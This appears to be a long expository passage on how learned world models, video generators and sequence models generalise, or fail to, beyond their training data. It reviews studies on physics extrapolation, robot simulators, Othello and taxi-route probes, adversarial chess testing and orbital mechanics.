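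Because of the weighting, uncommon situations also have little effect on the model even when they are in the data. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video world model on recordings of 200 simulated control tasks. The 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of the total, and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7%. When they continued training with every task sampled equally often, the squared error of the predicted videos fell by about 18%, though some of this drop may come from the extra training.

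### Continuing an unfamiliar context

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, from the tokens before it. Many video models similarly predict the next frame from earlier frames. The probability of a whole sequence is then the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the divergence splits into one term for each context c, meaning each possible beginning of a sequence:

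KL(q, p) = Σ q(c) × KL(q(next | c), p(next | c))

A context with zero probability has zero weight in the training loss. There is no indirect pressure on its continuations either, because the probabilities of continuations add up to one separately for each context. Giving probability to a strange continuation of an unseen context therefore takes none away from the continuations of familiar contexts, and the training loss is the same however the model continues the unseen context.

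A model uses the same parameters for every context, so training on familiar contexts also shapes how it continues unfamiliar ones. In practice, then, the continuation is not arbitrary but depends on the model's inductive bias. Suppose engineers train a next-frame predictor on the household robot's recordings from a house without mirrors. If the owner later hangs one up, the predictor might show the reflected robot growing larger as the real one approaches, or it might show the reflection turning away into a side room, since the training loss does not distinguish between the two.

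The argument applies only to contexts that the process behind the training data would practically never produce. Nearly every long prompt that people give a language model is missing from its training set, but most are well inside the support, just like a new photograph of a dog.

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into video over several steps and don't compute the probability of a frame directly. Their training loss is still an average over the training videos, so it has the same blind spot. (Whether a low probability can at least serve as a warning that an input is unfamiliar is a matter for a later section.)

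### Errors that become inputs

During training, a next-frame model usually predicts each frame from real frames. In use, it has to work from frames that it generated itself, and any error in one frame becomes part of the input for the next. Let e be the error in an object's position, let L be the factor by which each step multiplies the existing error, and let δ be the new error that each step adds:

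eₜ₊₁ = L × eₜ + δ

Suppose a simulator generates 15 frames a second and each frame adds one millimetre. The error after 20 seconds, or 300 frames, depends almost entirely on L:

| L | Typical situation | Error after 300 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A ball settling at the bottom of a bowl | 1 centimetre |
| 1 | A box sliding across a floor | 30 centimetres |
| 1.02 | A pole balanced on its end | 19 metres |

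A second effect is that errors can carry the model out of its training distribution. A frame with a slightly melted gripper resembles nothing in the recordings, so training has done little to constrain what the model generates next. Suppose the chance of a serious mistake is 0.1% per frame as long as the frames look familiar. A 300-frame video then contains an average of 0.3 bad frames if the model always recovers on the next frame, and 41 if it never recovers. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that, for this reason, the total error of a system that learns by imitating a demonstrator can grow with the square of the task's length. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth from the error on single frames, which is what training measures.

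Yann LeCun has used similar arithmetic to argue against language models, saying that the chance that an answer contains no errors falls exponentially with its length. This assumes that errors are independent and permanent. But language models can learn from the many corrections in written text, and they can often fix a slip in a calculation. Video models have less to learn from, because real footage never contains a physical mistake that a later frame corrects.

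### Learning the laws of motion from videos

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a video generator can learn physical laws from videos. They built a two-dimensional simulator to make videos of three events: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball falling under gravity after a sideways launch. They trained diffusion models from scratch on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. The models had 22.5, 89.5 or 310 million parameters, and for constant motion they also tried 456 million. To test each model, they gave it three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and had it generate the rest of a 32-frame video. They then measured the average difference between the balls' true and generated velocities.

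When the test speeds and sizes were within the training range, more data and larger models both helped. For constant motion, the smallest model with the least data had an error of 0.022. The 310-million-parameter model with the most data had an error of 0.012, which is almost perfect, since the same measurement on the real videos gives 0.010. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as high. Scaling made no consistent difference there. The 89.5-million-parameter model's error went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358 as the data increased, and the largest model did no better.

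Constant motion follows one of the simplest laws, in which the next position is the present position plus a fixed step. This law is linear, so a ReLU network that received position and speed as numbers should be able to extrapolate it. But the video generator works with compressed images, and an image's pixels do not change linearly as a ball moves across it. Adding the numbers to the model's input does not fix this. According to the project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, models of colliding balls that also received the initial state as numbers had slightly higher errors outside the training range, and models that received it as text had much higher errors.

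In further tests, researchers trained one model only on slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4). When it received a ball of intermediate speed, it did not apply the law, and the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two groups. With a narrower gap in the training speeds, the model usually got the intermediate ones right. In the collision videos, the models also did well on missing combinations of speeds that the training data surrounded, but made large errors beyond the data's outer edge. The convex hull of the training data is therefore quite a good guide to performance when engineers compute it from the two speeds that matter, though it is a poor one when they compute it from thousands of pixels.

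Another model was trained only on fast balls, moving in both directions. Given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes generated a ball that suddenly reversed direction. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models copy the nearest training case. A slow ball moving right is surprisingly close in velocity to a fast ball moving left, and nothing in the training data ruled out the switch.

They also tested which attributes determine the "nearest" training example. When a model trained only on red balls and blue squares was shown a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square right after the input frames. It likewise turned a red square into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases, so colour took precedence over shape. Tests of the other pairs gave the order colour, size, velocity, shape. Parts of this order are only tendencies, because the models usually kept both size and velocity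 when the two conflicted. The order is poorly suited to robots, for which an object's shape usually matters more than its colour.

Results were much better for new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which jars, bars, sticks and balls fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, which gives 70 combinations. They kept ten of these for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos were physically plausible.

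| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

These figures are for the 456-million-parameter model. When the 89.5-million-parameter model was trained on 60 combinations, 24% of its videos of new combinations were implausible. The number of videos and the number of combinations rose together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. But the results on familiar combinations hardly changed, which suggests that the variety of combinations mattered more than the number of videos. A plausible video can also be inaccurate, for example if a ball bounces convincingly but in the wrong direction.

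The first section put out-of-range values and new combinations in the same grade of unanticipated input, but scaling affected them differently. Scaling helped with new combinations of familiar objects and with unfamiliar values inside the training range, but not with speeds and sizes outside that range. The experiments did not include any new kind of thing.

An obvious objection is that these were small models that had never seen anything except coloured shapes. A generator trained on much of the world's video might have picked up a better bias. *Apple-π* (2026) tests 11 recent models on 400 videos of objects that fall, slide and collide, and the best dedicated video generator, Seedance 2.0, scored 0.473 out of 1. This is imperfect evidence about physics, because two of the five tasks require the model to write numbers or a formula into the picture. On predicting the motion itself, though,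 the widely used generators Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5 scored only about 0.15. Broad training has evidently not solved the problem yet. (How far predictive models pick up hidden structure in other domains is the next section's subject.)

### Encoder, dynamics and decoder

Most learned simulators for robots have three parts. An encoder compresses a camera image into a short list of numbers. A dynamics model takes these numbers and the robot's next action, and predicts the numbers for the next moment. A decoder turns the prediction back into an image. Some planning systems leave out the decoder and compare the compressed predictions with a compressed image of the goal.

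Hansen and Wang describe a typical failure for each stage. The encoder and decoder can misrepresent the initial scene. Given a maze it had never seen, their model could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. A mistake in the encoder affects everything after it, because the dynamics model then predicts from the wrong maze. The dynamics model can also ignore the action and generate much the same video whatever the robot does. Over many steps, the simulation can drift into impossible events, such as the ball in Pong teleporting back into play after a point.

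Hansen and Wang argue that all three failures come from gaps in the training data. Their evidence is strongest for the encoder. On ten tasks it had never seen, the squared error of its reconstructed images was more than 100 times as high as on ten familiar tasks. An encoder from Wan 2.1, trained on a far larger and more varied collection, reconstructed both sets equally well. Their own encoder did too after further training that included recordings of the new tasks. The argument is less secure for the dynamics, and they point out that they tested only a 350-million-parameter model, and only on simulated tasks.

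### Missed grasps and misplaced failures

Developers want to use such simulators to test robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions. A real robot needs someone to supervise it and tidy up after every attempt, while a simulator can run day and night. A simulator is useful for this only if it reproduces failures as well as successes. *GigaWorld-1*, a study of this use, analyses more than 324,000 simulated runs paired with real ones.

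*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen et al., 2026) compared seven simulators with recordings of real actions. The recordings cover 335 episodes in which a robot or a human hand picked fruit, hung up towels, poured water or pulled drawers. Most lasted about two minutes and contained several attempts. In the episodes that people controlled, about 40% of the attempts failed, so a simulator that always showed success would do badly. Each simulator received the opening images and the recorded actions and generated the remaining images. The study then checked the result of every attempt, and the positions of the arm and the objects, against the recordings. In one case the real gripper missed the fruit, but the generated gripper picked it up.

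The simulators were much better at predicting the arm's movement than its effects. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the position of the object it handled. Errors also accumulated, and Cosmos 3's score for visual accuracy dropped from 53.99 over the first 30 seconds to 26.60 over whole episodes. GE-Sim 2.0's score fell only from 73.86 to 63.33, so a steep decline is not inevitable.

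O'Shei attributes the false successes to training data in which grasps nearly always succeed. This can't fully explain them for the benchmark's main robot, because about 20% of the attempts in its training recordings were failed or poor ones. Maximum-likelihood training may also contribute. A grasp's success can depend on a few millimetres that are hardly visible in the image. If a model cannot tell good attempts from bad ones, and four in five succeed in training, its loss is lowest when it shows success four times in five, even for attempts that really failed. Similarly, when balls barely fitted through a gap, Kang and colleagues' model sometimes generated a plausible video with the wrong outcome.

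WorldOracle fixed the actions in advance. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead let each policy react to the images the simulator generated, so a wrong image could lead to a different action. Its largest test ran each of five policies 50 times on each of 20 two-armed tasks. It used RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator, as the reference, and ran it twice to show how much of any disagreement was due to chance.

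The best of the seven learned simulators had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference when predicting which policies succeed more often. The other six scored 0.26 or lower, while two runs of the reference had a correlation of 0.942 with each other. GE-Sim 2.0, which held up well in WorldOracle's long episodes, scored 0.26. Even the best simulator was almost useless for predicting at which stage of a task each policy fails, with a correlation of 0.052 against 0.903 for the reference. The simulators' estimates of how often policies make planning and execution mistakes were also off by between 15.9 and 33.5 percentage points on average, compared with a difference of 6.1 points between two runs of the reference.

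The most worrying result is that the simulators usually understate how much small changes to a scene affect a policy's success rate. Zhang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of similar scenes with very different success rates in the reference. In one pair, a policy that adjusts a bottle succeeded every time when the bottle was turned to −60 degrees and never at −80 degrees. Two simulators predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. Across all pairs and simulators, 400 of 420 predictions (95.2%) understated the size of the change. Selecting pairs for their large differences could have exaggerated the true changes, but the differences held up when the researchers measured them again with fresh runs. A developer who relied on these simulators would therefore tend to overestimate a policy's robustness.

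### A different colour or starting position

Planning is a demanding test of a learned simulator because a planner tries action sequences that nobody recorded. The planner also tends to find the simulator's mistakes, since it picks the sequence with the best predicted result, and a sequence can rank first because its prediction is wrong.

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested planning on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In familiar conditions, planning succeeded 94% of the time with a world model called LeWM and 92% with another, DINO-WM, while a policy trained to imitate expert demonstrations succeeded 75% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can predict the effects of new action sequences in a familiar setting. However, on a second task, moving a cube, LeWM did worse than imitation (72% against 84%) and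 DINO-WM did about as well (86%). A third world model, TD-MPC2, reached only 12% on Push-T. Maes and colleagues suspect that the planner chose actions unlike those in the model's training data, and that the model predicted their effects wrongly.

They then changed the appearance of the scene in a separate test. Success in that test was lower even without any changes, so its figures are not comparable with those above.

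| Change to the scene | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Size of the agent | 22.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Shape of the block | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

Changing the background's colour did the most damage to LeWM and PLDM, even though the background has no effect on how the block moves. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a different type of model prioritises colour. DINO-WM lost little when the agent changed colour, perhaps because its encoder came from a network trained on many ordinary images, but its planning was already poor.

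Even with the usual colours and shapes, some starting positions cause large errors. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a search method, BasinLens, to find such starts among the environment's valid settings. It uses previous trials to estimate where errors are likely to be high, tests promising starts, and then varies the worst ones it has found, one feature at a time. In Push-T, each run could test 64 starts from a list of 12,016. BasinLens found an error above a fixed threshold in 54.7% of runs, compared with 40.6% for a standard optimisation method and 10.9% for random choice. The advantage over the standard method could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

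The result for random choice suggests that only about 20 of the 12,016 starts exceeded the threshold, though this estimate is based on seven successful runs out of 64. Failures this rare would barely affect an average score. However, starts next to the worst ones had about twice the error of starts near randomly chosen points, so the failures were not isolated. In another environment, where an agent moves between two rooms, changing only the starting position raised the error in its predicted location from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels.

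A search for the worst cases produces a list of specific situations that engineers can check and add to the training data. It can't show how often such failures would occur in use, and Shi and colleagues do not estimate this.

### Simulating events that never happened

The strongest practical argument for learned simulators is that they can generate events too rare or too dangerous to wait for. In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model based on Genie 3, a general-purpose simulator from Google DeepMind. It generates matching camera images and laser-scanner readings, and engineers can control it with driving commands, changes to the road layout, or written descriptions. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant on the road. Its cars had presumably recorded few of either, but Genie 3 had learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to apply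 some of that knowledge to simulated readings from Waymo's own sensors.

A simulator can therefore contribute events that are missing from one company's recordings but present in another's. It can also combine familiar things in new ways, and Kang and colleagues found that more varied data helped most with such combinations. The fatal crash in Tempe involved a pedestrian, a bicycle and a road, and a good simulator could have produced many versions of that scene on request. There is also some evidence of transfer to entirely new tasks. Without further training, Hansen and Wang's model scored 0.276 out of 1 when used for planning on ten unseen tasks, compared with 0.118 for random actions. That score is well short of competence, but it shows that the model had learned something reusable.

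The simulator is limited because everything it generates depends on its training data, its built-in biases, the engineers' requests and random numbers. Running it for longer adds no further observations of the world. If the household robot's engineers train a simulator on loads of up to 10 kilograms and ask it for 10,000 stops with a 30-kilogram box, they will get 10,000 samples of its inductive bias. The videos may look convincing but will contain no evidence about whether the chassis presses on the carpet.

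The simulator also can't determine how common an unrecorded event is. Ninety nights without anyone in the hallway at three in the morning are compatible with a nightly chance of one in a thousand or one in a million, and generating a thousand such walks doesn't help to choose between them. If engineers let the simulator run without further instructions, rare events will stay about as rare as its training made them. To see more of them, somebody has to ask for them, and as with hand-written models, designers can only ask for what they think of. A general instruction to generate something unusual may help a little, but what counts as unusual also depends on the training data.

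This affects how much developers should conclude from a simulated test. A crash in simulation is a useful lead, because engineers can examine the scene and decide whether it could really happen. A clean record is much weaker evidence, especially given the tendency in WorldFailBench to understate how badly a small change can affect a policy. A simulated elephant on the road may only need to be large, solid and slow to move, since the car just has to avoid it. A robot lifting a wet glass needs a simulator that models friction accurately, and few videos show how slippery a glass is.

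## Whether predictive models learn how the world works

The video generators in the last section predicted familiar motion almost perfectly but failed on unfamiliar speeds. A model that is accurate on familiar inputs may have learned the states and rules that produced the data, in which case it should also work for out-of-range values and new combinations that follow the same rules. Or it may have learned shortcuts that match those rules on the training distribution but not elsewhere.

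"Recovered" has an exact meaning when the world has finitely many states and definite rules, as a board game does. Histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, and those that lead to different states must eventually allow different ones. A model has recovered the world if the continuations it accepts match the true ones in both respects.

### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

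A model whose next-step predictions are right after every possible history has recovered the world in this sense. But being nearly right is only weak evidence of this. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a simple game. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A move is legal if the column still has room. A model that names columns at random, with no information about the board, will name a legal one in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

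Accuracy, like the training loss, hardly reflects situations that are rare or absent from the data. A network that has learned the underlying rules can therefore score the same as one that has learned shortcuts, if the two differ only in those situations. To tell them apart, researchers have looked inside networks, tested them in unusual situations, and studied how they learn new tasks.

### A board inside an Othello network

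The best-known evidence that predictive models can recover the structure behind their data comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs in a line between two of their own. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language model trained on 20 million lists of random legal moves. Each move was a single token, such as "C5", and the network received no information about the board, the rules or which squares are neighbours. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

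Memorising games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. (Different openings can lead to the same board, so some of the boards may have been familiar, but the lists of moves were not.)

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network using a probe, a small second network that learns to predict the contents of each square from the first network's internal signals. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

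A probe can pick up information that the network itself never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the network's internal signals until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, and then let the network continue. Its predicted moves fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position. If the change had made no difference, the average would have been 2.68. The intervention worked at least as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors. Nothing in the training data resembles those boards, so this result is hard to explain unless the network represents something like a board and applies something like the rules to it.

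Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes the board more simply than it first seemed to. A probe limited to weighted sums correctly classified only 75% of squares when it looked for black and white discs, but 99.6% when it looked for "mine" and "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also found the board layout in seven language models that they trained on the game.

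There is also evidence that the same network uses shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, it often computes which moves are legal before it has computed the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough by then, because an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move. Even at 99.6% accuracy per square, about a quarter of boards would have at least one square wrong if errors fell on squares independently.

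### What a capable agent must have learned

The Othello network shows that training can produce a representation of the state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain an approximate transition rule for its environment, however engineers built or trained the agent. Brooks's robots had encouraged the hope that intelligent behaviour did not require such a model, but Herbert, which worked without one, only had to collect cans.

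The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can see the current state, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then put down the box", or a choice between such sequences. The theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and that, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

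In the proof, an observer recovers the transition rule by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first action. Suppose the household robot has to push a door that opens with an unknown probability. The observer gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press the left button and then have the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or press the right button and then have it open more than r times in ten pushes. The robot's choice of button shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If the true probability is 0.7, a perfect agent presses right for r = 6, because the chance of six or fewer openings is 35%, and left for r = 7, because the chance of seven or fewer is 62%. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can conclude that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives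 the whole rule.

For an imperfect agent, the error in each extracted probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and about 0.011 for goals of 5,001 steps. An agent that can achieve very long goals therefore needs an accurate model, even if it often fails.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, since the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. They also tested the extraction on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition, but the extracted model was still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models,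 even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments that agents can only partly observe. For agents that sometimes choose at random, the new proof requires δ to be below one half.

The result is less surprising given the goals, since an agent that handles "at most seven times out of ten" well must, almost by definition, have information about how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues expect other sets of simple tasks to give the same result, but they haven't yet identified them. They also point out that the theorem shows only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

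Rare events can be missing from the model altogether. If an event's probability P is one in a thousand, δ is 0.1 and the goals have 51 steps, the limit on the error is 0.0067. That is nearly seven times P, so an agent could meet the standard while treating the event as impossible.

More importantly, the theorem derives a model from competence, but doesn't guarantee that any amount of training will produce that competence. Richens and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, writing that an agent's ability to generalise "is ultimately bounded by their ability to learn how the world works". They mention that the openness and complexity of real environments and the shortage of data limit that ability. They expect some learning during use to be necessary where an agent can't learn an adequate model beforehand. For example, a robot could satisfy every condition of the theorem in a house without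 mirrors, but the theorem would imply nothing about what the robot does after the owner hangs one in the hallway.

### Detours in Manhattan

The strongest evidence for shortcuts comes from models that do a task extremely well until it changes slightly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained language models to predict the next turn in directions for Manhattan taxi rides, which they generated from a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under randomly varied street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets.

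By the usual measures, all three models had learned the map. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a probe could recover the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The first model found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of start and destination that were not in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues then tested the two parts of the definition of recovery directly. The compression score measures whether the model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. The distinction score measures whether the model finds the continuations that are legal from one place but not from another. In a separate test, they replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones and counted how often it still produced a valid route.

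| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varied lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns should affect roughly a third of the routes. Failures rose by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the first model fail.

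The random-walk model handled detours far better. A likely reason is that random walks contain every kind of wrong turn, so its training data included thousands of similar detours, which fall outside the training distribution of a model trained on shortest routes. The random-walk model was also larger than the first model and had about 40 times as much data, but this is probably not the main reason. The second model was equally large and had 14 times as much data as the first, yet it did slightly worse than the first.

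Even that model had not recovered the map. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the street plan implied by its routes, they had to include streets that run in impossible directions and cross above other streets. Occasional errors could not account for this, because adding errors at the same rate to routes from the true map gave a much more accurate drawing. But the model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half its turns, so a model with an incoherent map can evidently still navigate well in many cases.

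On the same compression and distinction scores, the Othello network trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as someone forced unusual moves on it. The famous board representation is therefore a finding about one kind of training data, in which every legal move is equally likely to appear.

### Chess openings that nobody plays

Random detours can miss weaknesses that a deliberate opponent would find. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models, using six collections of games and four training methods. They asked whether each model was sound, meaning that it always produces a legal next move after any legal sequence of moves. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a model cannot learn from examples alone to produce all legal sequences and no others, but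 that it can in principle learn to be sound.

Their strongest adversary plays White and always chooses the legal move that maximizes the probability the model gives to its most likely illegal reply. The attack succeeds if the model eventually plays an illegal move. None of the models was sound. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the most data chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The best model trained on random games was in that range, but the attack still succeeded against it in 97% of games.

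A model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess looked much safer. The adversary succeeded in just under 39% of games that began with openings from the model's training data. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model was steering games back towards familiar positions, so they started it from random but legal openings instead. The adversary then succeeded in 66.7% of games after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. The familiar openings were only ten moves long, so the comparison is not exact. Still, an opponent that moved at random also did better, with its success rate rising from 10.7% to 49.5%. The rules of chess do not depend on the opening, so a model that had learned them would not have become less reliable.

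The models may still have learned something about chess despite these failures. The adversary can read the model's probabilities and search for its weakest points, and one illegal move in a long game counts as a failure. The test checks the strong claim that a model covers everything, but it is a poor guide to how often the model would fail in ordinary games.

Balogh and Jelasity also found that a chess network's internal representation of the board affects its moves less than the Othello experiments would suggest. A probe could read the board, but training a model to represent it better hardly improved soundness. The network made many of its illegal moves even when the probe read the board correctly. They probed the network's last layer, where it may already have finished using the board, so the choice of layer may partly explain the conflict with the Othello result.

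### What a model learns next

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues used a different test, the inductive bias probe, which examines which functions a model tends to learn from a small amount of new data. Newton's laws are useful because they help with problems other than the one that led to their discovery. A trained model that contains such laws should therefore learn related tasks quickly and in a way characteristic of those laws.

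For Othello, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give each possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take a small set of games and train a copy of the model to predict the label of the board that each list of moves leads to.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other games.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy of the model, many times.

The test checks whether the copy's predictions depend on the board. It does not score accuracy, because there is no correct answer for a board whose label the copy was never given. A model respects the state if two games that lead to the same board get the same prediction each time. It distinguishes states if two games that lead to different boards often get different predictions. Both scores are necessary because a model that always predicts 1 respects the state perfectly but does not distinguish any states.

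A language model trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 for respecting the state and 0.62 for distinguishing states, where 1 is perfect. A model of the same design with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on the games therefore gave the model no useful tendency to learn functions of the board.

The original task may explain this result. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and the models tended to treat such boards alike. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. A language model can reread the full list of moves before each prediction, so it needs only enough of the board to predict the next move. This also helps reconcile the result with the earlier experiments, because a network can compute most of the board and use it to choose moves without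 relying on it when it learns something else.

In one experiment, they simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a language model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, even in systems outside its training data. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for a short formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The formula that fitted the model's predictions made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems; for one sample, it was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)).

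The test is harsher than it looks because positions alone may reveal little about the size of the force. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier sun hardly does. The reference model that recovered Newton's law received the masses directly. But the lack of masses can't explain the whole failure. A model that had learned the law and lacked only the masses would still predict a weaker force at a greater distance, and three of the five published formulas don't include distance.

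### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the failure came from three avoidable choices in how the model was set up, and they changed each one.

The first was the way the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. To an untrained network, the tokens for two neighbouring intervals are no more related than any other two tokens. The trained network had learned only a rough map, on which a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, it is hard to compute forces. Liu and colleagues found that fewer, wider intervals gave a better map. Entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers made learning a map unnecessary.

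Vafa and colleagues had found that tokens worked better than ordinary numbers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors, which often sent the planet into the sun or out of the system. So their second change was to add random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to recover from small mistakes. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every data set size they tried.

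The network still did not represent Newton's gravitational force accurately. When it could see the last 100 positions, a weighted sum of its internal signals accounted for about 99.8% of the variation in the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit, but only about 90% of the variation in the force. Describing an orbit as an ellipse was Johannes Kepler's approach, which preceded Newton's by most of a century. The third change limited the network to the last two positions. The figure for the force then rose to about 99.9%, and the figure for the ellipse fell to about 90%.

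This is a real advance on the earlier result, because it shows that an ordinary language-model design can represent gravitational force without anyone writing in the formula. It also has limits. The simulation had one planet and a fixed sun, which makes it simpler than the original. The evidence comes from probes for quantities that the researchers already had in mind, and they did not repeat the inductive bias test or ask the network to learn a new task. The short context also makes the finding less surprising. Over a short time step Δt,

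next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that predicts a planet's next position well from only two earlier positions has to estimate the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force.

The abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* suggests a compromise on whether models can learn from data alone. The added biases "do not need to know that much about the underlying law", but without them the law is "impossible to learn". The first claim is fair for smoothness and noise, which would suit almost any physical system and are much weaker assumptions than the hand-picked features in the earlier sine-wave experiments. "Impossible" is too strong, because the evidence is only a handful of failed settings.

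Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because Newton's equation needs exactly two, so they used their knowledge of the answer. Someone who did not know the law would probably try several context lengths and keep the one that predicted best. In these experiments that would have been a long context, which leads to Kepler, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. The designers therefore supplied the bias that favored Newton over Kepler, though this was much less than supplying a written law of gravity.

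The ellipse is more than a shortcut, because it correctly describes the orbit of any planet bound to a single sun, including planets the network has never seen. It fails when a second large planet comes close or a spacecraft fires its engine. A model that computes forces could handle those cases if it were given the extra force. Liu and colleagues speculate that their Newtonian network would extrapolate better for this reason, but they didn't test it. Both descriptions are correct for the orbits in their data, and those orbits don't indicate what kind of unfamiliar case will come next.

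## How trained systems perform on unfamiliar inputs

A direct way to test how a trained system handles unfamiliar inputs is to give it inputs unlike its training data and count the mistakes. The evidence comes from models that researchers train from scratch on known data sets and from frontier systems, the most capable general models of their time. Researchers know exactly what the first kind was not trained on, but these models are usually small and do only one job. People increasingly rely on frontier systems, but hardly anybody outside the companies that build them knows what is in their training data, so an input that looks new may resemble that data.

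### Photographs from new places

The early tests used image classifiers. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, to ordinary test photographs. The same year, Andrei Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects deliberately shown at odd angles and in odd rooms. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ordinary photographs. WILDS, released in 2021, covers changes that arise in practice, such as a switch to tissue slides from a hospital that did not contribute to the training data. Nearly everything in these tests is a new combination, a familiar thing in an unfamiliar pose, light or place.

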